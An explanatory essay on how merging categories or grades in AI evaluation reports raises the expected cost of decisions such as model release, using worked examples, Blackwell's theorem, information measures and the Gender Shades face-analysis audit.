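# Merging test categories or grades in AI evaluations and what it costs the decisions they inform

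## What a merge does to an evaluation

An AI evaluation is a test whose results inform a decision about an AI system, such as whether to release it, who may have access to it, or what to repair before the next version. Evaluators give the system a set of inputs, score each response, and combine the scores into a report. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern as common to most of the field. An image classifier, for example, gets a 1 for each picture it labels correctly and a 0 for each mistake, and the researchers then reduce the scores to a few figures such as percentage accuracy. Burnell and colleagues complain that this last step makes it hard to see where a system fails, and that researchers seldom explain the choices behind it.

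### Categories, grades and merges

Evaluators divide inputs into test categories and results into grades. A test category is a group of inputs that they report together, such as all prompts on one hazard. Grades can be pass and fail, or five levels of risk. Both divisions are partitions, which means that every item belongs to exactly one group.

An invented test has 100 prompts that ask for help with a biological weapon and 100 that ask for help with spam. Each reply is graded as a refusal, partial help or full help. The full results fit in a small table.

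| | Refusal | Partial help | Full help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| Spam | 60 | 20 | 20 |

A merge, or coarsening, replaces two or more categories or grades with one, so the report no longer shows them separately. For example, an evaluation might test a model on 200 prompts, some about biology and the rest about spam, and grade each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. Merging the two categories leaves 150 refusals, 24 cases of partial help and 26 of full help. Merging partial and full help into "failure" instead leaves 10 failures on biology and 40 on spam. Doing both leaves only the total, 50 failures in 200 prompts. A model with 40 failures on biology and 10 on spam would get the same total.

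Refinement, the reverse of merging, splits a category or grade into smaller ones. Burnell and colleagues mention a spatial reasoning benchmark whose results researchers split by concept. The systems did much worse on problems about "boundary" than on problems about "top" or "bottom", a difference that was not visible in the overall score.

The exact definition comes from economics. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, writes $\omega$ for the true state and $\Pi(\omega)$ for the group of the partition that contains it, which is all that an observer learns. A partition $\Pi$ is a coarsening of $\Pi'$, and $\Pi'$ a refinement of $\Pi$, if

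$$\Pi'(\omega) \subseteq \Pi(\omega) \quad \text{for every } \omega.$$

The finer partition always narrows down the truth at least as far as the coarser one. The definition covers both categories and grades, because merging either leaves the reader unable to distinguish some complete sets of results that the full report keeps separate.

People merge categories or grades because a single figure is quick to compare and because small samples make the results for narrow categories noisy. Graders may also be unable to tell fine grades apart reliably. And many decisions are yes or no, so somebody has to turn the scores into one of two answers.

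Whether a merge does damage depends on what the reader would have done with the detail. Decision loss is the rise in expected cost to a decision-maker who sees the merged report instead of the full one. Let $c(a,\theta)$ be the cost of action $a$ when the model's true condition is $\theta$. A decision-maker who reads report $R$ picks the action with the lowest expected cost given what it contains, and so expects to pay

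$$C(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_a \mathbb{E}\left[c(a,\theta) \mid R\right]\right],$$

where the outer average runs over the contents that the report might turn out to have. Decision loss is $C(\text{merged}) - C(\text{full})$. Liang works with payoffs instead of costs and defines the value of a signal as the gain over acting with no information; decision loss is the difference between two such values.

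Merging categories or grades can't improve the decisions of a reader with unlimited patience, since anyone with the full report could do the merging privately and reach the same decision. But most readers have limited patience, and more results can be harder to use. *From More to Better* (2026), on evaluation and experiments in digital products, notes that each new evaluation makes the results harder to interpret as a whole. A committee with an hour to review the results may well decide better from five numbers than from five hundred.

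### A release decision with two hazards

Suppose a developer must either release a model or hold it back. The model is hazardous in biology with probability 0.1 and, independently, hazardous in spam with probability 0.3. The tests are always accurate. Holding the model back brings a loss of 10, in a unit that covers both lost revenue and harm. Releasing it brings a loss of 100 if it has the biology hazard, with or without the spam hazard, 5 if it has only the spam hazard, and 0 if it has neither.

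| True condition | Probability | Cost of release | Cost of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hazard | 0.63 | 0 | 10 |
| Spam only | 0.27 | 5 | 10 |
| Biology only | 0.07 | 100 | 10 |
| Both | 0.03 | 100 | 10 |

Without a test, releasing has an expected cost of $0.10 \times 100 + 0.27 \times 5 = 11.35$. Holding costs 10, so the developer holds.

A test that identifies each hazard lets the developer choose row by row. The developer releases a clean model at no cost, releases a model with spam alone at a cost of 5, and withholds any model with the biology hazard at a cost of 10. The expected cost is $0.27 \times 5 + 0.10 \times 10 = 2.35$.

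Now suppose the report gives only the number of hazards. The developer still releases models with zero hazards and holds models with two. A count of one has probability 0.34, and in about a fifth of those cases (0.07 out of 0.34) the hazard is biology. Releasing a model with one hazard would therefore have an average cost of $(0.07 \times 100 + 0.27 \times 5)/0.34$, or about 24.6, well above the cost of 10 for holding it. So the developer holds every model with one hazard, and the expected cost is $0.37 \times 10 = 3.70$. The decision loss is 1.35, all of it from holding models that could have been released with a tolerable spam problem, because the count doesn't show which hazard a model has.

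If the cost of releasing with spam alone rises from 5 to 50 and nothing else changes, a developer who knows that spam is the only hazard now holds the model too. With the full report, the developer releases only in the clean case, at an expected cost of 3.70. The count leads to the same actions at the same expected cost. The merge removes the same detail as before, but the decision loss is now zero. For a spam cost of $s$, the decision loss is $0.27 \times (10 - s)$ when $s$ is below 10 and zero otherwise.

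Two further merges of the same results show how little the number of grades has to do with the loss.

| Report | Possible readings | Expected cost, spam alone costs 5 | Expected cost, spam alone costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which hazards | 4 | 2.35 | 3.70 |
| How many hazards | 3 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Any hazard or none | 2 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Biology hazard or not | 2 | 2.35 | 10.00 |
| No test | 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

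When spam does little harm, a yes or no on biology is as useful as the full list and more useful than the count, even though the count has more possible readings. The biology verdict becomes worthless if spam does great harm, because a model without the biology hazard still has a 0.3 chance of the spam hazard. Releasing that model would mean an average loss of 15, so the developer withholds the model whatever the test finds. Neither the count nor the biology verdict is a coarsening of the other, so each can be the better report for some decision-maker. Blackwell's theorem gives the condition under which one report is at least as good as another for every decision-maker. Ranking reports by bits instead of by number of readings would not make the ranking reliable either.

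The kind of mistake a merge causes can also depend on how likely each hazard is. If the spam cost stays at 5 and the probability of the biology hazard falls from 0.1 to 0.01, a count of one nearly always means spam, so releasing the model has the lower expected loss. The decision loss falls to 0.63, less than half of what it was, but all of it now comes from releasing models with the biology hazard, the severe harm the test was meant to catch. At the higher probability, the merge made the developer too cautious instead.

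### The same merge under different decisions

Whether a merge does harm, then, depends on the decision it informs. This is also true of published evaluations. Developers usually test a model both before and after they add mitigations, which are safeguards such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that the two results together inform a release decision in a way that neither can alone. A developer that reports only that the finished model refuses is merging models that lack a dangerous capability with models that have one but refuse to use it. This merge may do little harm when the decision is whether to offer access through the developer's own servers, since the paper judges that a model with the capability may be safe there with appropriate restrictions. But the paper treats a dangerous capability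 found before mitigation as ruling out open-weight release, in which anyone can download and alter the model, so for that decision the merge hides whether the model has the capability that would rule release out.

Burnell and colleagues cite a similar case from medicine, in which an AI system was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six found. A hospital choosing a single reader could rely largely on the overall figure, but a hospital deciding whether to use the system alongside its radiologists would need to know which cancers the system and the radiologists each miss.

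Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, conclude that evaluators should establish which decision depends on a test before they design it. They also want to know at the outset whether experts will study the results or an automatic procedure will turn them into a verdict. Their running example is an official who must decide whether to allow a system that might help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. The scope of the decision also determines which categories matter. If the official's territory has no nuclear plants, the official doesn't need a separate result for attacks on them.

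A merge that looked safe tends to go wrong when one evaluation serves several decisions. *From More to Better* gives the example of a test on one debugging task. Developers can use the test to decide what to fix in a coding agent, but its bearing on the launch depends on how often users meet the weakness and how serious the consequences are. Other tests act as guardrails, and a rare but damaging failure on one of them may block a launch even if average quality has improved. Merging the debugging test into a general coding score might never change a launch decision, but developers would still lose the result they needed. Merging a guardrail test into that score could change the launch decision.

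### Merging results, coarser collection and merged publication

A single figure may come from any of three acts, which differ in who can recover the detail. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluation into selecting the test items, scoring the model on each, and aggregating the scores.

A merge at the aggregation step combines results that have already been collected. The individual scores still exist, so whoever holds them can undo the merge or try a different one. BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, has a leaderboard that combines the results into one overall score. Burnell and colleagues point out that a simple average gives a task on understanding sports the same weight as a task on causal reasoning. Anyone with the scores for each task can recompute the average using different weights.

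Coarser collection happens earlier, when evaluators choose the items or decide how to score them, and they can reverse it only by testing the model again. Gekker and colleagues observe that a model can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing, by eliminating the wrong options, or by understanding the subject. All three earn the same mark. If the evaluators kept only the chosen option, no later analysis can separate models that guessed from models that understood the subject.

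Testing on fewer items is still often sensible. Hofmann and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how difficult and how informative each test item is, and used it to pick items suited to the model under test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, this gave more valid and less variable scores than random sampling, with one fiftieth of the items. But using fewer items makes it harder to break the results down later. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a run of 100 items has fewer than two per subject on average.

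The main argument for a coarse test is that it costs less. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing what an evaluation reveals against its burden, judged relative to the developer's size and capacity, and suggests evaluating in tiers. In the two-hazard example, with spam alone at a cost of 5, the developer could run a cheap test that only counts hazards, then run a finer one when the count is one, which happens 34 times in 100. That recovers the entire loss of 1.35. Each finer test saves about 4 on average, so it is worth running if it costs less.

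In the remaining act, merged publication, the developer keeps the full results and gives outsiders a summary. The developer's expected cost is then 2.35, while a customer with the same costs who sees only the count has an expected cost of 3.70. The three acts differ most clearly when circumstances change after the test. Suppose releasing a model whose only hazard is spam costs 50 when the developer runs the test, and a better spam filter later reduces that to 5. A developer that merged its own results can go back to its files and release the models that have only the spam hazard. If the instrument produced only a count, the developer has to test again. A customer who has only the published count must ask the developer for the full results or pay for its own test.

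Outsiders have usually had only the merged results. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared file format in which each summary record can link to a companion file with the individual prompts, outputs and scores. Its public database held more than 200,000 aggregated results by May 2026, but the companion file is optional, so contributors can still submit the summary alone.

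The law can also require developers to publish results in merged form. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires large developers of frontier models to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and of the results, no later than the release of a new model. Developers may redact information that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. The same provision does not require them to keep the detail that a summary leaves out, although both kinds of omission may have the same effect on a later reader.

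Readers also can't tell from a total alone which of the three acts produced it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes to partly remedy this with standard documentation for published scores that shows what information is missing, including details of how evaluators scored the responses. It sets no minimum standard for completeness and leaves readers to judge whether they know enough to act on the score.

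## How the loss from a merge is measured

Calculating a decision loss requires knowing how much the reader loses from each action and how likely each condition of the model is. Report writers often know neither, because an evaluation report goes to several readers with different stakes. Statisticians and economists have therefore looked for ways to compare two reports without assuming one reader's losses. The most general is a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in papers of 1951 and 1953.

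### Blackwell's theorem

Report $M$ is a garbling of report $R$ if a person who holds $R$ could produce $M$ without looking at the model again, with or without added noise. Let $P(r \mid \theta)$ be the probability that $R$ shows result $r$ when the model's true condition is $\theta$, and let $Q(m \mid \theta)$ be the same for $M$. Then $M$ is a garbling of $R$ if there are probabilities $g(m \mid r)$, the same for every $\theta$, such that

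$$Q(m \mid \theta) = \sum_r g(m \mid r)\, P(r \mid \theta) \quad \text{for every } m \text{ and } \theta.$$

A merge is a garbling with no noise. Each full result leads to exactly one merged result, so $g(m \mid r)$ is 1 for that merged result and 0 for the others. A clerk who copies the full report and gets one entry in ten wrong at random also produces a garbling, but not a merge.

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) states the theorem for a finite number of conditions and bounded costs. Under these assumptions, $M$ is a garbling of $R$ exactly when every decision-maker can do at least as well with $R$ as with $M$, whatever their costs and prior beliefs.

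The easy half holds because a reader with the full report can merge it themselves and then follow any rule that works on the merged report. The best rule for the full report therefore does at least as well as the best rule for the merged one. If the garbling involves noise, the reader draws $m$ at random with probabilities $g(m \mid r)$ and applies the rule to $m$.

Conversely, if $M$ is not a garbling of $R$, some decision-maker does better with $M$. In the two-hazard example, nobody can work out the biology verdict from the number of hazards, or the number from the verdict, so each report suits some decision-maker better than the other. The verdict is better for a developer who loses 5 by releasing a model with spam alone, and the count is better for one who loses 50.

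Together, two merges of the same results can also restore detail that each one loses. A reader who has both the count and the biology verdict can tell which hazard a count of one refers to, and so recovers the full list. Comparing two laboratories that merged differently is harder. If one publishes only counts and the other only biology verdicts, a like-for-like comparison has to use groups that can be worked out from either report, which Liang calls a common coarsening. Here even the finest common coarsening puts all four conditions into a single group, so the comparison can't show any difference between the laboratories' results. The verdict doesn't separate a clean model from one with spam alone, the count doesn't separate spam alone from biology alone, and the verdict doesn't separate biology alone from both.

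The theorem guarantees that the finer report is at least as useful only when the coarser one can be computed from it. This is always possible when people merge results they have already collected, but it may not be when they collect coarser results from the start. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time when choosing between pass and fail, but the best pass-or-fail verdict that can be computed from the same judge's ten-point scores is right 90% of the time. The direct verdicts are then not a garbling of the scores, so some decisions will go better with the two grades than with the ten.

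### Merges that cost nothing

Blackwell's theorem gives the direction of the loss but not its size, and the size may be zero. Take two results with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let $C_1(a)$ and $C_2(a)$ be the expected cost of action $a$ after each. A reader of the merged report has to choose one action for both, while a reader of the full report can choose separately:

$$\min_a \left[p_1 C_1(a) + p_2 C_2(a)\right] \;\ge\; p_1 \min_a C_1(a) + p_2 \min_a C_2(a).$$

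The two sides are equal exactly when a single action attains both minima on the right. So a merge causes no loss for a given decision when the same action is best after each of the results it combines.

This is why reporting only the count of hazards adds no loss when spam alone carries a loss of 50, because holding is best whichever single hazard the model has. When spam alone carries a loss of 5, no single action is best for both hazards.

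Checking this condition takes much less knowledge than calculating a loss. A developer who would certainly hold the model back after either of two results can merge the two without working out how much worse one is than the other.

A merge causes no loss in any possible decision only if the results it combines support the same beliefs about the model. If they do, every action has the same expected loss after each result, so learning which one occurred wouldn't improve any decision. If they don't, some decision depends on the difference. Suppose two results are equally likely, and one puts the probability of a hazard at 0.2 and the other at 0.3. A developer loses 25 by holding the model and 100 by releasing it if it has the hazard. With the full report, the developer releases after the first result, for an expected loss of 20, and holds after the second, for a loss of 25. The average is 22.5.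 The merged report puts the probability at 0.25, where either action has an expected loss of 25, so the decision loss from merging is 2.5. Merging results with any two different probabilities causes a decision loss when the loss from holding falls between their expected losses from releasing.

A summary that meets the stricter condition is called a sufficient statistic. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) defines a summary $T$ of some data as sufficient if, given $T$, the distribution of the data no longer depends on the unknown quantity. For example, if a model fails each of 100 prompts independently and with the same unknown probability, the number of failures is sufficient, and a report can leave out their order without losing any information about the failure rate. This is because, given 30 failures, every order in which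 they could occur is equally likely whatever the failure rate.

Pooling data of this kind also reduces the variance of an estimate. Paxton gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$. An estimate from the first flip alone has variance $\theta(1-\theta)$, and averaging $n$ flips reduces that to $\theta(1-\theta)/n$.

The argument does not hold when the prompts fall into categories with different failure rates. In the invented test with 100 prompts on each hazard, the total of 50 failures could be 10 on biology and 40 on spam, or the reverse. These two splits are equally likely if the model fails equally often on both kinds of prompt, but the first is far more likely if the model fails more often on spam. The split therefore provides evidence about the model that the total leaves out.

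### Information loss in bits

Few merges meet the stricter condition exactly, and people then want a number for how far a merge falls short. The usual one is Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it:

$$H(R) = -\sum_r P(r)\log_2 P(r).$$

The tests in the two-hazard example are always accurate, so the information loss from a merge is the entropy of the full report minus the entropy of the merged one. The full list of hazards has an entropy of 1.350 bits (the match with the decision loss of 1.35 is a coincidence) and the count has 1.101, so the merge removes 0.249 bits. All of that loss comes from a count of one, which has probability 0.34 and leaves 0.734 bits of uncertainty about which hazard the model has ($0.34 \times 0.734 \approx 0.249$).

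The costs appear nowhere in this calculation, so the information loss is the same whether releasing with spam alone costs 5 or 50.

| Report | Bits lost | Decision loss, spam alone costs 5 | Decision loss, spam alone costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which hazards | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How many hazards | 0.249 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Any hazard or none | 0.400 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Biology hazard or not | 0.881 | 0 | 6.30 |
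| No test | 1.350 | 7.65 | 6.30 |

The biology verdict loses more than three times as many bits as the count, but a developer who can tolerate spam can decide just as well with it as with the unmerged results.

An information loss in bits is nevertheless the decision loss for one particular problem. As Iqbal and Rainforth explain, entropy is the lowest expected loss when a reader must state a probability for each condition and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true one. With the full list, the reader is certain and the penalty is zero. After a count of one, the reader puts 0.206 on biology and 0.794 on spam, so the penalty is 2.28 if the hazard is biology and 0.33 if it is spam. The average over all cases is again 0.249. There is no reason why a developer deciding on a release should face the same penalties.

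When a test is noisy, the entropy of a report includes detail that has nothing to do with the model. If a model fails 30 of 100 identical prompts, recording which ones it failed takes about 85 bits, none of which help estimate its failure rate. The reports should therefore be compared by how much each reduces uncertainty about the model's condition. A merge that loses no bits by this measure meets the stricter condition and is safe for every reader. If it loses any, it will make some decision worse, though that decision may be one that nobody faces.

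### Izumo's measure for ordered grades

Grades, unlike hazards, have an order, and a merge normally joins neighbouring grades. Izumo (2025), in *Quantifying Information Loss under Coarse-Grained Partitions*, builds a measure for this case, with school marks as the main example. Izumo uses "coarse-grained partition" to mean a division of an ordered scale into intervals. Each gap between neighbouring scores either has a cutoff or doesn't, so a scale of $n$ scores has $2^{n-1}$ such partitions. All 512 partitions of a ten-point scale preserve the order of the scores, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

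Izumo's criterion is how well a reader could reconstruct the original distribution of scores. The reader knows only the share of results in each merged grade and spreads it evenly over the scores inside. If $P(u)$ is the true share of score $u$, and $u$ belongs to a merged grade $G$ that contains $|G|$ scores, the reconstruction is

$$Q(u) = \frac{P(G)}{|G|}.$$

The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

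$$D = \sum_u P(u)\log_2\frac{P(u)}{Q(u)}.$$

The loss from a merge is zero only if the scores within each merged grade were equally common before the merge, which Izumo regards as highly exceptional.

Suppose an evaluation sorts a model's replies into four grades, from A for harmless to D for dangerous, with shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Merging A and B replaces their shares with 0.40 each, and the loss is $0.50\log_2(0.50/0.40) + 0.30\log_2(0.30/0.40)$, or 0.036 bits. Merging C and D replaces their shares with 0.10 each and loses 0.038 bits. The two losses are almost equal, even if D is the only grade that matters.

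Suppose blocking a reply carries a penalty of 10, letting a dangerous reply (grade D) through carries a penalty of 100, and letting any other reply through carries none. With all four grades, the reader blocks only D, and the average penalty is 0.50 per reply. Merging A and B doesn't change this. If C and D are merged, a quarter of the replies in the merged grade are dangerous, so letting them through would carry an average penalty of 25 each. The reader therefore blocks them all, which raises the average penalty across all replies to 2.00, an increase, or decision loss, of 1.50.

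Entropy gives a different answer again, with a loss of 0.764 bits for merging A and B and 0.162 bits for merging C and D. The harmful merge, C and D, looks milder because it affects fewer replies. When two grades with combined share $w$ are merged, the entropy loss and Izumo's loss always add up to $w$ bits, so for a given $w$ one is highest when the other is zero. Entropy measures how uncertain a reader remains about the grade of a single reply, while Izumo's divergence measures how wrong the reader would be, over the whole set of replies, to assume an even split between the merged grades.

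Izumo doesn't recommend the divergence for every purpose. In an example with ten students and a scale from 0 to 10, the pass mark that loses the least information is 7, at about 0.55 bits, and only one student passes. Izumo argues that if a score of 6 is enough to follow the next course, the teacher should set the pass mark at 6, although the loss rises to about 0.61 bits. The divergence is a baseline for readers who want to know the distribution of scores, but the consequences of wrong decisions may call for a different cutoff.

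### The refinement score

Entropy and Izumo's measure both look only at the grades, so neither can register that D replies are dangerous and C replies aren't. A score from the study of forecasting brings the outcome in. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, think of a weather forecaster as someone who sorts days into bins, one for each probability of rain that the forecaster announces. If $a_s$ is 1 when it rains on day $s$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $\bar a(b_s)$ is the frequency of rain in the bin that contains day $s$, the refinement score over $t$ days is

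$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(a_s - \bar a(b_s)\right)^2.$$

The average variance of outcomes within the bins measures how well a forecaster sorts cases, and lower is better. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who announces 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days scores 0, while one who announces 50% every day scores 0.25. Both are perfectly calibrated, because it rains as often as they announce, but only the first separates rainy days from dry ones.

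Grades can replace forecasts in this calculation, and "dangerous" can replace rain. The four grades in the example have a refinement score of zero because every reply in D is dangerous and no other reply is. Merging C and D creates a bin that holds a fifth of the replies. A quarter of the replies in that bin are dangerous, so the merge raises the score from zero to $0.20 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.0375$.

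| Merge | Izumo's loss, bits | Entropy loss, bits | Rise in refinement score | Decision loss per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.036 | 0.764 | 0 | 0 |
| B with C | 0.037 | 0.413 | 0 | 0 |
| C with D | 0.038 | 0.162 | 0.0375 | 1.50 |

Foster and Hart show that splitting a bin can never raise the refinement score. This is because the average of a set of numbers has the smallest total squared distance to them. After a split, each new bin has its own average, which fits the bin's items at least as well as the old average did. A merge reverses a split, so it can never lower the score.

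*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) extends the result from squared distance to all proper scoring rules. A scoring rule sets a penalty for each combination of forecast and outcome, and it is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probability. Let $H(p)$ be the expected penalty for forecasting $p$ when $p$ is the true probability. Apart from a constant, the refinement score is then the average over the bins of $H$ at each bin's frequency. For every proper rule, $H$ is concave, which means that its value at an average of two points is at least the average of its values at those points. Merging two bins replaces the average of their values of $H$ with the value of $H$ at their average frequency, so the score can't fall.

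This matters for merges because every decision defines its own proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is the loss from the action that would be best if the forecast were right. The extension therefore reproduces the easy half of Blackwell's theorem, with observed frequencies in place of beliefs.

If neither of two sortings refines the other, the choice of rule can decide which looks better. Foster and Hart give an example with ten periods. The first sorting has two bins of five periods, and the event occurs once in one bin and four times in the other. The second has a bin of six periods in which the event occurs three times, a bin of two in which it always occurs, and a bin of two in which it never does. Under the quadratic rule, the second sorting is better, with an error of 0.30 against 0.32 (the paper adds up the errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles the figures). Under the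 spherical rule, which is also standard, the first is slightly better, with 0.1754 against 0.1757.

A low refinement score on past data is weak evidence that fine grades are informative, because even a random split usually lowers the score a little, and giving each item its own bin always lowers it to zero. To test whether an extra grade is informative, evaluators have to estimate the outcome frequencies on one set of replies and compute the penalties on another.

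### Where to put the cutoffs

A designer who may use only a few grades has to choose the cutoffs between them. Lyu, Suen and Zhang (2024), in *Coarse Information Design*, solve this problem for a true score $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and a reader whose expected payoff depends only on the average score that a grade implies. Let $u(x)$ be the payoff when that average is $x$. If $u$ curves upwards everywhere, more information always helps, and the best grades are intervals. Each interval between cutoffs $s_{k-1}$ and $s_k$ has an average score $x_k$, and the best cutoffs satisfy

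$$x_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\theta \mid s_{k-1} < \theta < s_k\right], \qquad s_k = \frac{\int_{x_k}^{x_{k+1}} s\, u''(s)\, ds}{\int_{x_k}^{x_{k+1}} u''(s)\, ds}.$$

In the second equation, each cutoff is also an average, taken between the two neighbouring grade averages and weighted by the curvature $u''$ of the payoff. Lyu and colleagues call this property dual expectations. Cutoffs should therefore sit close together where scores are common and where the payoff curves most sharply, because a small change in the expected score there has the most effect on what the reader should do.

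With two grades there is only one cutoff, and the equations are easy to solve in simple cases. In these cases, a high score means danger, and scores are either spread evenly or get steadily rarer towards 1, with density $2(1-\theta)$. The curvature is either constant or proportional to the score.

| | Constant curvature | Curvature grows with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores spread evenly | 0.500 | 0.577 |
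| High scores rare | 0.382 | 0.461 |

The cutoff moves down, towards the many safe models, when scores at the dangerous end are rare, and back up when sensitivity is greater at that end. A designer who looks only at how common the scores are would put the cutoff at 0.382 in both cases on the bottom row. With more grades, if the density and the curvature are both log-concave, the intervals are narrowest around one point on the scale and widen on either side. Lyu and colleagues observe this pattern in the energy-efficiency ratings of houses and cars.

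A reader with only two actions is an extreme case. If the expected payoff from each action changes in proportion to the score, the payoff from the better action consists of two straight lines that meet at the score where the reader switches from releasing to holding. All the curvature is at that corner. Lyu and colleagues assume a smooth payoff, but as a smooth bend sharpens into a corner, the cutoff approaches it. By the first of the two zero-loss conditions, two grades with the cutoff at the corner cause this reader no loss, and any further grade is useless to them. If a second reader switches at a different score, adding a cutoff there prevents loss for both.

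### Readers who follow a fixed rule

All these results assume that readers take the best action available given what the report shows. Iqbal and Rainforth study cases in which someone other than the experimenter acts on the data, using a rule the experimenter can't change, such as when a regulator applies a prespecified test to a drug trial. In these cases, more information can do harm.

Suppose a developer loses 10 by holding a model back and 100 by releasing one that has a particular hazard. Holding minimizes the expected loss whenever the probability of the hazard exceeds 0.10, but company policy requires a hold only from 0.25 upwards. A merged report puts the probability at 0.30, so the developer holds and loses 10. The full report splits this case into two equally likely ones, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.40. Under the policy, the developer releases in the first case, with an expected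 loss of 20, and holds in the second, with a loss of 10. The expected loss is therefore 15 with the full report, compared with 10 with the merged one.

Let $r(b)$ be the expected cost of following a rule when the reader's belief is $b$. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that, for rules that depend only on this belief, more information never raises the expected cost, whatever the reports, if and only if $r$ is concave. For the best rule, $r(b)$ is the smaller of $100b$ and 10, which is concave. For the company policy, $r(b)$ climbs to 25 and then drops to 10. It is not concave, because its value at 0.30 is below the average of its values at 0.20 and 0.40.

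The same developer can also gain from detail. If the full report had split the case into probabilities of 0.05 and 0.55, the expected cost would have fallen from 10 to 7.5. A developer with a fixed rule therefore has reason to check what a particular merge does, and one who can lower the threshold to 0.10 would do better to lower it than to withhold detail. Iqbal and Rainforth tried their approach on problems that included clinical trials and image acquisition, and designs that took the reader's rule into account often did substantially better than designs that didn't. None of the problems was an evaluation of an AI model, but a committee that skims a long report and acts on the most striking number is also following a fixed rule, so a shorter report can lead it to a better decision.

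### What the evaluator cannot tell apart

All these measures compare a merged report with the full one, which contains only the distinctions that the evaluator could draw. The preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes an evaluator's perception as a partition that groups together inputs the evaluator can't tell apart. Let $P(s)$ be what the evaluator perceives of input $s$. Any verdict $f$ can depend only on $P(s)$, so $f(s) = g(P(s))$ for some $g$. If two inputs look the same to the evaluator, so that $P(s) = P(s')$, they get the same verdict, $f(s) = f(s')$.

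If a rubric covers only the final answer, an evaluator using it can't distinguish a correct answer reached by sound reasoning from one reached by flawed reasoning. Adding grades doesn't help, because the evaluator still has no basis for grading the two answers differently.

A loss calculated from the rubric's own marks leaves out this merge, which happened before any marks were given. To measure it, a second grader has to read the reasoning as well, at least for a sample of answers, and that grader's report serves as the full one. Suppose the second grader reads 100 correct answers and finds flawed reasoning behind 20. A user wants to apply the same methods to new problems, where the sound methods will work and the flawed ones will fail. Relying on a method that fails costs 30, and replacing a method costs 10. With only the rubric's marks, the user relies on every method, because that costs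 6 on average and replacing every method costs 10. With the second grader's report, the user replaces only the 20 flawed methods, at an average cost of 2. The decision loss is therefore 4 per answer, and no merge of the rubric's grades could have caused it, because all 100 answers have the same mark.

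## Face analysis accuracy pooled across sex and skin type

Until 2018, people who tested face analysis software seldom recorded the skin type of the people photographed, so nobody could calculate error rates by skin type from most of their results. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) recorded skin type and tested three commercial products that classify people in photographs as male or female.

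### The 2018 audit

The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which is based in China. Each company sold sex classification as part of a larger package for software developers, and none gave accuracy figures on existing benchmarks in its documentation.

Buolamwini and Gebru first labelled the faces in two existing benchmarks. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for classifying sex and age. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women. The researchers therefore built a more balanced set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because their parliaments had many women and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

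A dermatologist gave each face one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a scale doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker", because someone judging skin type from a photograph can easily be one type off. They assigned sex from names, titles and appearance, and used only two labels because the products did.

They ran the tests in April and May 2017, with these results.

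| Error rate, % | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

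Burnell and colleagues use the Face++ results as their example of a misleading pooled score. The product was 90% accurate overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Photographs from the African parliaments were lower quality on average, which could have explained the difference. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African photographs, which were as sharp as the European ones and showed people of many skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that subset and no one else. The researchers still don't conclude that dark skin by itself causes the errors, because skin type may correlate with face shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

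### Why two separate breakdowns are not enough

Suppose a buyer will accept a product only if its error rate is at most 15% for every group. Microsoft's product meets that limit overall, for each sex and for each skin-type group. It fails only when the results are split by sex and skin type together, because its error rate for darker-skinned women is 20.8%.

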